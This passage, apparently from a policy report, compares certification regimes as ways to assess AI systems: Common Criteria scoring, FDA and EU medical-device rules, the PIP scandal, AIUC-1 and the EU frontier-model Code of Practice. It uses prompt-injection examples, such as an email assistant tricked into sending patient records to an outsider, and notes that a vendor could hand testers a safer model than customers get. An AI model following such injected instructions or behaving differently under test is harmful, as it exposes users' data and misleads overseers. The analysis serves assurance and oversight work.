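An AI system's score can change overnight because successful prompts are easy to copy. Suppose a team of experts spends three weeks finding a prompt that makes the hospital's email assistant send patient records to an outsider. The team has unlimited access to the assistant and uses public information and an ordinary computer. On the general table, the attack scores 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 10, so the assistant could pass at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2.

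If somebody then posts the prompt online, a layman can use it within minutes, so the score falls to zero and the unchanged assistant fails at every level. Common Criteria acknowledges that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack, but its table has no separate score for repeating one.

The smartcard method handles this better because it gives separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it, then adds them. It also assumes that whoever finds the attack shares full instructions with everyone. ENISA calls this the worst case, since rival criminals may not share their methods. For the hospital's assistant, finding the prompt scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Repeating it scores 2, for the computer. The total of 11 is below the 16 needed for the lowest rating, so the assistant fails even before anyone posts the prompt.

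Even if finding the attack had taken experts in several fields more than four months with several kinds of custom-built equipment, the total would be only 22, which is in the second-lowest of the four passing bands. A product therefore can't get a high rating on this table if anyone can repeat an attack on it, unless finding that attack also took inside knowledge or many copies of the product. The same rule seems right for AI systems.

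Two other smartcard rules would be easy to apply to AI systems. If attackers extract a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack adds no points. A prompt that works on every copy of a model is similar. Certification bodies also decide when a new type of attack has become established, after which the time spent inventing it no longer counts. For AI systems, they would have to make that decision within days.

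Random outcomes are less of an obstacle than they seem, because evaluators can convert the chance of success into the average time an attacker needs, as they did for guessing the PIN. If a prompt succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries and each try takes ten seconds, the attacker needs just under three hours on average, which gets zero points for time.

The conversion fails when the attacker gets only one or two chances, for example because staff would notice a series of strange emails. A success rate of one in 1,000 would then be real protection, but none of the five factors measures it directly. Common Criteria leaves unlikely chance events out of its basic model but lets evaluators use them to justify a different rating. An AI version would need a fixed rule for adjusting ratings this way, or each laboratory would use its own.

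FIDO's levels for spoofs are a partial precedent, and so is the work of GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices. An expert group there applies the smartcard method to software vulnerabilities. Software attacks, like attacks on AI systems, are easy to copy. The group must also deal with large amounts of complex code and long lists of public weaknesses in limited time.

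Frequent updates would cause more trouble for AI systems than for smartcards. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so most new versions would probably count as major changes. A provider that updates its model every few months could lack a valid certificate much of the time.

The greatest difficulty may be the rule that one working attack is enough to fail a product. No model in Gray Swan's spring challenge would have passed under that rule. A maker who claimed that its model never obeys hidden instructions would probably fail even at AVA_VAN.1, once evaluators found a published attack that still worked.

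The maker could make a narrower claim. In the hospital's case, a small conventional program could check every email the model tries to send and block any that contain patient records. The evaluators would then examine and attack that program, much as Schell wanted them to examine a security kernel instead of a whole operating system. This approach suits harms that consist of a definable action, such as sending a file or making a payment. It is far less useful against bad medical advice, because no small program can reliably recognise such advice.

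## Medical devices: penetration-test reports, notified bodies and the PIP implant scandal

Assessors of medical devices mostly read about attacks that the manufacturer arranged, whereas Common Criteria laboratories attack a product themselves. The medical device approach is closer to what happens when an AI company offers a red-team report as evidence. In the US the assessor is a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the EU it is usually a notified body that the manufacturer pays. The scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP showed how badly a notified body can fail when it relies on the manufacturer's documents.

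### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes even a device with only a USB port, because somebody could connect it to the internet whether or not the manufacturer intended that.

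A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including those that outsiders report;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches, on a regular cycle for ordinary vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

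Section 524B does not mention penetration tests. The FDA recommends them in its guidance, which is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The section's own requirements, which include patching, are binding. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) reported that in October 2023 the FDA would add them to its "refuse to accept" checklist for submissions. The law perhaps requires patching but not penetration testing because a test covers one version of a device that patients may use for many years.

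### What the penetration-test report should contain

The FDA recommends that a penetration-test report cover:

- the testers' independence and technical expertise;
- the scope of the test;
- its duration;
- the methods;
- the results, findings and observations.

The manufacturer should state whether its own staff or outsiders did the testing, and how independent the testers were of the device's designers. The FDA advises that third-party testers may sometimes be necessary to ensure that the problems found are properly addressed.

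If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report, because a summary could easily leave out an embarrassing finding. The manufacturer adds its own assessment of the findings and explains why it has left any unfixed or postponed a fix. For postponed fixes, it should say when the new software will come out, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it and how long that will take. Feffer and colleagues found that AI companies often did not report how they had fixed the problems their red teams discovered, information an FDA reviewer would expect to see.

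The FDA's list is shorter than the one needed to compare attack success rates. It omits the number of attempts and a judge's error rates because the agency doesn't ask for a success rate. The FDA thinks nobody can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, so it asks manufacturers to assess how easy each vulnerability is to exploit instead. If a penetration tester exploited one, the FDA expects real attackers to become more able to do so over the device's life.

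This approach suits ordinary software, where an attacker who finds a flaw can often exploit it every time. It also avoids treating an attack that succeeded once in 300 attempts as a negligible risk. For a language model, though, a reviewer would still want to know how many tries an attack takes.

### Where the test fits in the submission

Suppose a company sells AI software that reads chest scans over a hospital network and moves urgent cases to the top of the doctor's list. Outside testers spend three weeks attacking it and find that anyone on the network can swap one patient's scan for another's. Under the FDA's guidance, that finding affects several other documents:

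| Document | What it covers | What the company must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Possible attacks on the whole system, the defences against them and the assumptions behind both | Whether it wrongly assumed that the hospital network was safe |
| Risk assessment | How exploitable each weakness is and how it could harm patients, before and after repair | Whether a swapped scan could delay treatment, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
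| Software bill of materials | Every component, its level of support and the date when support ends | Whether the flaw is in a purchased component that the supplier no longer maintains |
| Update plan | Who looks for vulnerabilities, how often, and how patches reach devices | How quickly every hospital will get the repair |

The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, block or replay messages. A company that followed this advice would have listed the attack before testing began and could have asked the testers to focus on it.

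The guidance also calls for traceability, which means that a reviewer can follow a risk from the threat model through the risk assessment to the test. The reviewer can then check whether the testers attacked what the company itself considered most dangerous. A red-team report submitted alone doesn't allow this check, because skilled testers might have spent three weeks on the login page without trying to tamper with a scan, and the reviewer would have no threat model to compare their work against.

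Penetration testing is also only one of four kinds of security test that the FDA recommends. The other three check whether the company implemented each security requirement, whether its defences work against the listed threats, and whether the software contains vulnerabilities. The vulnerability tests use more systematic methods, such as feeding the software malformed data, scanning it for known flaws and analysing its code. These methods examine parts of the software that an attacker with three weeks might never reach.

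Manufacturers should separately consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. An attack that works on every copy of an AI model could have a similar effect, and a count of findings would not distinguish it from a flaw in one machine.

The amount of documentation a device needs depends on its security risk. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs little, but one that controls a treatment or joins a network needs much more. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer should repeat its security tests at intervals that suit the risk, for example every year.

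### How the FDA decides

The testers only report what they find. The FDA decides whether the device may be sold, and it can refuse even if the penetration test finds no vulnerabilities.

Under 510(k), a common FDA procedure, the manufacturer has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently discovered threat. The agency could ask for more test data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably find the software not equivalent, because nurses depend on accurate alarms. The reviewer has to consider the risk at the time of the decision, even though the testers may have done good work before anyone knew of the threat.

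Some AI failures fall outside this review. The FDA generally does not count the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety or effectiveness. If the hospital's email assistant sent patient records to an outsider, that would mainly be a matter for privacy law, even if the assistant were a medical device.

Model updates are more difficult. The guidance classes algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone as generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, so manufacturers can submit less security documentation for them. This is sensible for a corrected formula, but retraining an AI model can change how it responds to manipulated inputs even if everything around it stays the same. An old red-team result might then no longer apply. The FDA will still consider known security concerns, whatever the type of change, but it can't consider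 those nobody has found.

In a 510(k) review, the FDA looks at what the manufacturer's processes produced, such as test results and risk assessments, but does not decide whether the manufacturer complies with the quality-system rules. A notified body in the EU must also assess the processes themselves.

### What a notified body checks in an AI device

Notified bodies were assessing AI in medical devices for years before the AI Act. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from their European association, Team-NB, says that they treat such AI as medical device software and check it against the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation. According to Team-NB, the AI Act adds requirements on human oversight, logging and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, as well as its own rules on risk and quality management. For the company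 with the scan software, the assessor would have to check whether doctors can overrule the order of the list and whether the software works equally well for different groups of patients.

As in the AI Act's procedure for biometric systems, the notified body starts by reviewing the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, and can examine the data or arrange more tests if necessary. But Team-NB stresses that "further testing or scrutiny of data sets is not required by default".

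The position paper does not set conditions for accepting a report from an outside laboratory, so the notified body would presumably assess the penetration-test report along with the rest of the manufacturer's file. If the report were vague, the body might order its own test, and the manufacturer would have to pay for both.

Notified bodies also have a practical reason to rely on manufacturers' tests. To check the scan software independently, an assessor needs reliable scans that the company did not use in training. Team-NB reports that such data are scarce and hard to get. Access to the manufacturer's own data requires security measures and data-protection agreements that both sides may find too demanding. A red team could test how the software handles deliberately manipulated scans, but measuring how often it misses a tumour requires a large set of scans with known diagnoses.

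Team-NB expects that, without harmonised standards, notified bodies will compare each device with the state of the art, which takes more work than checking it against a standard. It also argues that its members already have substantial expertise in AI and that their main difficulties will be legal and administrative. This may be right, but Team-NB represents firms that sell these assessments, and its paper gives no figures on how often they catch a faulty AI device.

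### One assessment under two laws

Under the AI Act's route for regulated products, the notified body checks compliance with the Act's requirements as part of the medical-device assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarified that a manufacturer can include the Act's quality-management procedures in its existing quality system. One penetration-test report could therefore support both the medical-device and AI Act parts of the assessment.

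MedTech Europe (2026), a manufacturers' association, had asked lawmakers to simplify the arrangement by putting the AI requirements into the medical-device laws, and complained that industrial AI got an exemption while medical devices did not. In response to the political agreement, Team-NB pointed out that the format of the assessment had not changed. It was more worried that its members might need a new designation under the AI Act.

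The amendment does let manufacturers leave out parts of the AI Act where product laws already give equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. If the Commission decided that the medical-device rules on security were equivalent to those in Article 15, an assessor would judge the penetration test by the medical-device rules alone.

A separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's annex that lists products mostly exempt from the Act's direct requirements. The German Medical Association (2026) objected in July that this would reduce patient safety. It asked lawmakers to drop the change or write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Medical Device Regulation.

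Taylor (2026), in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*, reports that the Commission wants to abolish the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies carry out periodic reviews according to risk. For AI software that changes every few months, frequent reviews would be more useful than a fixed expiry date. But the expiry date guarantees that somebody will look at the whole device again, and a review schedule would have to guarantee this too.

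### How PIP deceived its notified body

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. As PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and approved the quality system. The documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory repeatedly but announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after thousands of women had received the implants.

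PIP became insolvent, so a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for failing to supervise the company properly. Germany's highest civil court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 (C-219/15). The Court held that the old Medical Device Directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

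According to Winau, Kaiser and colleagues in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, the Court accepted that the notified body's duties exist partly to protect patients. But a breach of those duties does not by itself entitle patients to compensation under EU law, and whether they can claim it depends on national law. Many legal scholars consider this inconsistent, and Winau and colleagues find their criticism quite convincing.

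The German court then rejected the patient's claim under TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP. German law can extend a contract's protection to outsiders only if the customer has an interest in protecting them through that contract. The court reasoned that PIP had bought the assessment to get its product onto the market. Patients may still have a claim under the law on wrongful harm, which has different conditions.

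French courts were less lenient. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found the company negligent. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on where she sued.

### Incentives and unannounced audits

Winau and colleagues trace the underlying problem to a conflict of interest. A notified body is meant to protect the public, but manufacturers pay it, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them satisfied. An authority can withdraw a careless body's designation, but Winau and colleagues argue that this may not be enough and that the risk of fines or damages would give notified bodies a stronger reason to be thorough. They were writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, under which notified bodies could be fined only for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The final Act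 also allows fines for breaches of several of their other duties.

Red-team firms have the same conflict of interest as notified bodies, since they too depend on the companies whose products they test. Public authorities usually don't supervise red-team firms, so accepting their reports instead of a notified body's assessment would remove the safeguard of public supervision and leave the conflict unresolved.

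The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the old directive, deals more directly with PIP's methods. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years, in addition to regular surveillance. During that visit, they must test samples of the devices or from the production process to check that they match the technical documentation. A manufacturer that changes its materials just after a visit could still go up to five years before the next unannounced one.

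### What an adversarial test might have caught

A suspicious tester could have bought PIP implants from hospitals and had a laboratory analyse the gel. If half the implants on sale contained industrial silicone, a random sample of five would include at least one such implant about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If only one in ten did, the tester would need 29 implants for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that the laboratory can reliably tell industrial silicone from medical-grade silicone. Either sample is far smaller than the thousands of prompts needed to find rare failures in an AI system.

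Testing implants is technically simple, but it works only if the tester chooses which ones to test. If PIP had supplied the samples, it could have sent five with the approved gel, and even an independent laboratory would have reported that they were fine. An auditor could also have made another simple check by comparing the amount of medical-grade gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

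Other adversarial tests might have missed the fraud. Squeezing the implants until they burst would have tested their strength, but would not necessarily have revealed what gel was inside. A red team that attacks whatever version an AI company provides could miss problems in a similar way, because the company could give it a more cautious model or stricter filters than customers get, or replace the model after the test. A closer equivalent of buying implants from a hospital would be to test the system unannounced through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those for the assessed version. This would be harder than analysing silicone because an AI system's answers vary between attempts, so a small difference might be due to chance.

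The PIP scandal is poor evidence for replacing notified bodies with red teams. TÜV Rheinland did too little testing of the actual product, and lawmakers responded by adding tests to the assessment. A penetration-test report commissioned by PIP would have been at least as easy to manipulate as the files. A single fraud also cannot show how often notified bodies miss dangerous products or how many they stop.

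For an AI device, the FDA needs the tester's original report and a clear link between the findings and the manufacturer's account of the risks. A notified body needs evidence clear enough to assess alongside the quality system and the rest of the file. Either can use a good outside test without having to accept the tester's conclusion.

The Court's ruling also suggests that a red-team report could oblige a notified body to act even if the manufacturer did not commission it. If independent researchers show the body that a certified device fails dangerously, the body may have to investigate, even where it had no general duty to run such a test. A clean report would not oblige it to approve anything. Winau and colleagues caution that the Court's findings on the old directive do not transfer automatically to other laws, so the legal effect under the AI Act is uncertain.

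## AIUC-1: a private certificate that requires repeated red teaming

AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, requires companies to submit their products to new attacks every few months, which none of the regimes described so far does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. No law requires the certificate, so companies seek it mainly to satisfy business customers. The scheme has written requirements, a review, a decision and follow-up tests, so it is a conformity assessment that includes red teaming, not a replacement for one.

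### The requirements and the outside tests

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reproduces the standard's 51 requirements at that date:

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep customers' data apart |
| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attack; filter inputs; block unauthorised actions |
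| Safety | 12 | Define the risks; prevent harmful and out-of-scope outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; name who approves changes; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

The AIUC-1 requirements that apply depend on what the agent can do and where the company uses it. At least five are optional, including a quality management system, alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and ways for users to stop the agent. The EU AI Act requires a quality management system and human oversight for every high-risk system, but an AIUC-1 certificate might provide no evidence of either.

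Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log each use of a tool. It may also require human approval for sensitive actions. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data.

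Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They cover harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other high-risk outputs that the company has identified, invented answers, unsafe use of tools, and resistance to attacks such as prompt injection. The two requirements concerning society are weaker because their main control is test results from the developer of the underlying model. A company that builds on somebody else's model can therefore rely largely on that developer's first-party evidence.

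### From scoping to retesting

The company and an audit firm first agree which agent to assess, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba. The auditor reviews policies, security controls and data handling. The agent then undergoes an adversarial test, which Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against the standard, describes as thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents. The company fixes the weaknesses, and the auditor sends its final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

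The certificate lasts twelve months and requires testing at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributed to the standard, adds that auditors review the operational, legal and technical controls once a year.

This schedule suits AI agents better than the Common Criteria rule that a certificate covers only one exact version. A company can update a certified agent between tests if it tests significant changes itself and a named person approves them. The schedule is also much tighter than ISO/IEC 42001's, the standard for AI management systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a three-year certificate.

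Three months is still a long gap between tests when anyone can copy a new attack. If new attacks appear at random times, the average wait until the next test is about six weeks. A company could also replace the underlying model the day after a test. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that such a change should trigger a targeted reassessment, but its own July requirements leave the testing and approval of changes to the company.

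### Who does what

Accredited certification separates several tasks that AIUC combines. The right-hand column follows ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers.

| Task | AIUC-1 | Accredited product certification |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | AIUC, with outside contributors | A standards body or the scheme's owner |
| Run the attacks | AIUC | A laboratory, or the certifier's own testers |
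| Review the controls | An audit firm that the company chooses | The certifier, or assessors for whom it takes responsibility |
| Help the company fix gaps | AIUC | Somebody other than the certifier |
| Approve the assessors | AIUC | An accreditation body |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | The certifier, after a review by people who did not gather the evidence |

Sources disagree about who approves the auditors. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, a wiki entry, says the US accreditation body ANAB does. But Schellman mentions ANAB only for its ISO/IEC 42001 work and calls itself an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from another firm that audits the controls, also ties its outside accreditations to ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC's submission refers to "AIUC-1-accredited external auditors" and cites a list on the scheme's own website. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1,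 a New AI Agent Certification*, an analysis by a cybersecurity executive, explicitly says that AIUC accredits the auditors. The wiki entry appears to have confused AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001.

AIUC does some checking when it approves auditors. Sensiba received provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the auditor at work, and announced full accreditation on 4 November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026). But no outside body seems to check AIUC itself the way accreditation bodies check certifiers.

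Like AIUC, the FIDO Alliance writes its own rules, approves laboratories and issues certificates, but it has the laboratories carry out the attacks. ISO/IEC 17065 would let AIUC run its own tests if other people reviewed the results. AIUC may already divide the work this way, but no accreditation body confirms this for buyers.

AIUC also helps clients fix the problems it finds, which is harder to reconcile with accredited certification. A Schellman author, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's team and the client look for gaps and then work together to close them. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from consulting for their clients, and the AI Act does the same for notified bodies, because someone who helped design a safeguard has a reason to find that it works.

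AIUC is independent of the companies it certifies and runs the attacks itself, so its tests are better third-party evidence than most commissioned red teaming, which the developer controls.

### What counts as passing

The published requirements set no numerical pass mark, though AIUC may apply one when it decides on a certificate. The company defines its own risk categories, severity levels and thresholds, and sets repair deadlines based on how serious the findings are. With FIDO's selfie certificate, by contrast, a buyer knows that no type of fake got through more than 10 times in 150.

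The certificate also doesn't show how the agent performed before the repairs. An agent that initially failed against ten of 3,000 attacks could receive the same certificate as one that failed against a thousand. The second agent's developer may have fixed the underlying problem or blocked only the prompts that worked. To tell which, a buyer would need to know whether AIUC used new attacks when it tested the repairs.

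AIUC has to spread its "thousands of scenarios" over several kinds of failure, so even a clean result is weaker evidence about each kind than the total suggests. Suppose it divided 3,000 independent attacks equally among the six required tests and none succeeded. By Kaur's rule for clean results, the attacks' true success rate for each kind of failure could still be about 0.6%. An agent facing 1,000 similar attacks a week might then fail six times, or more if the attackers adapt to it.

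According to Sensiba, the company receives the audit report and the technical results. The standard doesn't require the company to publish either, and calls for restricted access to records of adversarial tests. Keeping the attacks secret doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts and successes. Certified companies can display a trustmark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* is an example for a maker of customer-service agents. The trustmark shows that a company holds the certificate but doesn't show how its agent scored.

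A bank therefore cannot tell from their certificates which of two agents is safer. One agent might only read account balances while the other moves money, and their makers may have chosen different optional requirements. The certificates may also rest on different versions of the standard, which AIUC reviews every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents.

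Because AIUC tests every agent itself, its results could be more comparable than reports from different red-team firms, if companies released them with enough detail. But AIUC's testers may miss the same weakness in every agent. In the GreyZone comparison, each of the four automated services missed weaknesses that another found. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

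### Incentives and insurance

Supporters argue that AIUC-1 checks behaviour that other certificates leave untested. Chris Roe, a partner at Sensiba, says customers are asking AI vendors "questions that policies alone cannot settle". Sensiba and Schellman both sell AIUC-1 audits, so they have an interest in its success. The text of the standard does support them here, since a company cannot meet the six testing requirements with a written policy. Figures showing that certified agents have fewer incidents would be much better evidence for the scheme, but neither firm offers any.

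Zeltser first criticizes AIUC-1's scope. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A company could certify a cautious help-desk agent and advertise the certificate beside a more powerful product. Zeltser advises buyers to check what the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, a conflict of interest that notified bodies share. Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an established audit report on a service company's controls. Under AIUC-1, an audit firm alone cannot guarantee a vendor the certificate, because AIUC carries out the attacks and decides whether to certify. But AIUC also depends on these vendors for business.

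AIUC also profits from insurance for AI agents, and its certificate helps companies obtain that insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive failures.

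Their reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which has an interest in the testing market, reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and earns commission on a partner's policies. If so, the partner bears the losses first. AIUC could still lose the partner's business after too many claims, but that is a weaker and slower incentive than having to pay the claims itself. Insurance also covers only some harms. A policy might compensate a shop for mistaken refunds without giving anyone a strong reason to prevent small privacy breaches that never lead to a claim.

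In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and argues that certifications should "inform, and never substitute for, institutional and supervisory judgment". It also says a provider's certificate isn't enough to show that a bank has configured a particular agent properly. A certified agent can become riskier when a customer connects it to a payment system that AIUC never tested.

### The pairing with SOC 2

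In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, which governs SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their joint assessment the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments.

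AIUC-1 and SOC 2 cover different things. In a SOC 2 engagement, a licensed independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems, such as limits on who can reach customer data. Those controls could work well while a hidden instruction in an email still misleads the company's AI agent. AIUC-1 requires tests for that kind of failure, while SOC 2 covers the organisation around the agent more fully.

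The AICPA's involvement also brings in an established profession with its own licensing rules. But adding a SOC 2 report does not set a pass mark for the adversarial tests or make anyone outside AIUC responsible for checking them. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA opened a consultation on new SOC 2 criteria later that month, so a buyer may soon have to check which version of each standard an assessor used.

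Vendors are already using AIUC-1 in their marketing. BlackLine announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence that its agents resist attack well.

### The UK's plan for AI assurers

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) also raised the question of who should vouch for AI assessors. The government had consulted assurance firms, regulators and others. According to ICAEW, an accountants' institute whose members include auditors, the government found problems with the quality of assessments, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information about AI systems, and difficulty keeping up with the technology.

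Burges Salmon, a law firm, summarises the three remedies that the government considered:

- certify or register individual professionals;
- certify the processes that assessors use;
- accredit the firms that carry out assessments.

The government started with individuals and voluntary standards, and left the other two as longer-term goals. This order is reasonable if the main problem is a lack of skilled people, since an accreditation body can do little with a firm that has no competent testers. Starting this way would do less about the conflicts of interest in a scheme such as AIUC-1. A certified professional may be honest and skilled but still work for a firm that writes the requirements, runs the test and earns money from the result. A code of ethics might help that person object, but accreditation would let an outside body examine the firm.

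The roadmap led to a consortium. According to BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, its first-year tasks were to lay the foundations for a code of ethics and a skills framework. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK, describes a division of work in place by June 2026, with BCS leading on professional standards and the National Physical Laboratory and UK AISI working on innovation and measurement. techUK leads the industry advisory group. Several of these bodies stand to gain from the new profession, either because they would certify its members or because their own members would sell or buy its services.

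Accreditation has progressed separately for AI management systems. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, set up a project to accredit firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI now lists a UKAS accreditation for that work. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the companion standard for these certifiers, with rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest and auditors' knowledge of AI. A UK buyer can therefore find an accredited assessor of how a vendor manages AI, but that accreditation does not cover AIUC's red teaming of the vendor's agent.

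## Frontier models: outside evaluators where no conformity assessment exists

For misuse such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, AIUC-1 relies mainly on tests by the developer of the underlying model, and nobody certifies that model as a product. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, fall outside the conformity assessment that the EU requires for high-risk systems, and the United States has no federal equivalent. A regulator or buyer who wants outside evidence has to rely on evaluators to whom the developer grants access, a few government institutes, and people who attack the model after its release.

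Red-team results are therefore a stopgap here, and their value depends on who the evaluators are, what access they get and who can act on their findings.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. One duty is to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do so. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act.

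CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "presumption of conformity" and a strong incentive to sign the Code. The phrase is used more loosely here than for high-risk systems, where a harmonised standard creates a presumption in law. The Code is a way of demonstrating compliance that the regulator has agreed to accept.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not of AI systems. Even a thorough evaluation under the Code would therefore not test the hospital's email assistant as sold.

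The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what the Code requires of outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. In return, the developer must give them adequate access, which can include:

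- the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer;
- logits, the scores it gives to possible next words, which can reveal that a harmful answer was a close second;
- activations and gradients, which are measurements from inside the model;
- the versions with the fewest safeguards, which reveal what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

This is much more access than most red teams get. It may also be more than a notified body gets for a high-risk biometric system, because the body can demand the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed.

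The Code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators only if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the safety comparison rests partly on benchmark results.

The first exception saves work when a developer releases a small variation on an old model, but benchmarks may not be a reliable basis for judging security. In Gray Swan's injection competition, scores on a hard science test poorly predicted how well a model resisted attack. Two models with similar benchmark scores could therefore differ greatly in how easily attackers can misuse them.

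The Code lets a frontier developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator go ahead without outside evaluation, which is more lenient than anything in the high-risk rules. Under those rules, a company that needs a certificate but cannot find a notified body to issue it must wait unless a regulator grants an emergency authorisation. The Code's exception avoids blocking a model because of a shortage the developer did not cause, but it also means that the Code requires less outside evaluation when there are fewer qualified evaluators. The effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission defines "qualified" and "reasonable efforts".

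### Who counts as qualified and independent

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, has begun to answer the first of those questions. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented proposed requirements for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report published in October, describes a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

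In its report, the AI Office proposes that evaluators know the subject they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to evaluate systemic risk. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications, and they suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

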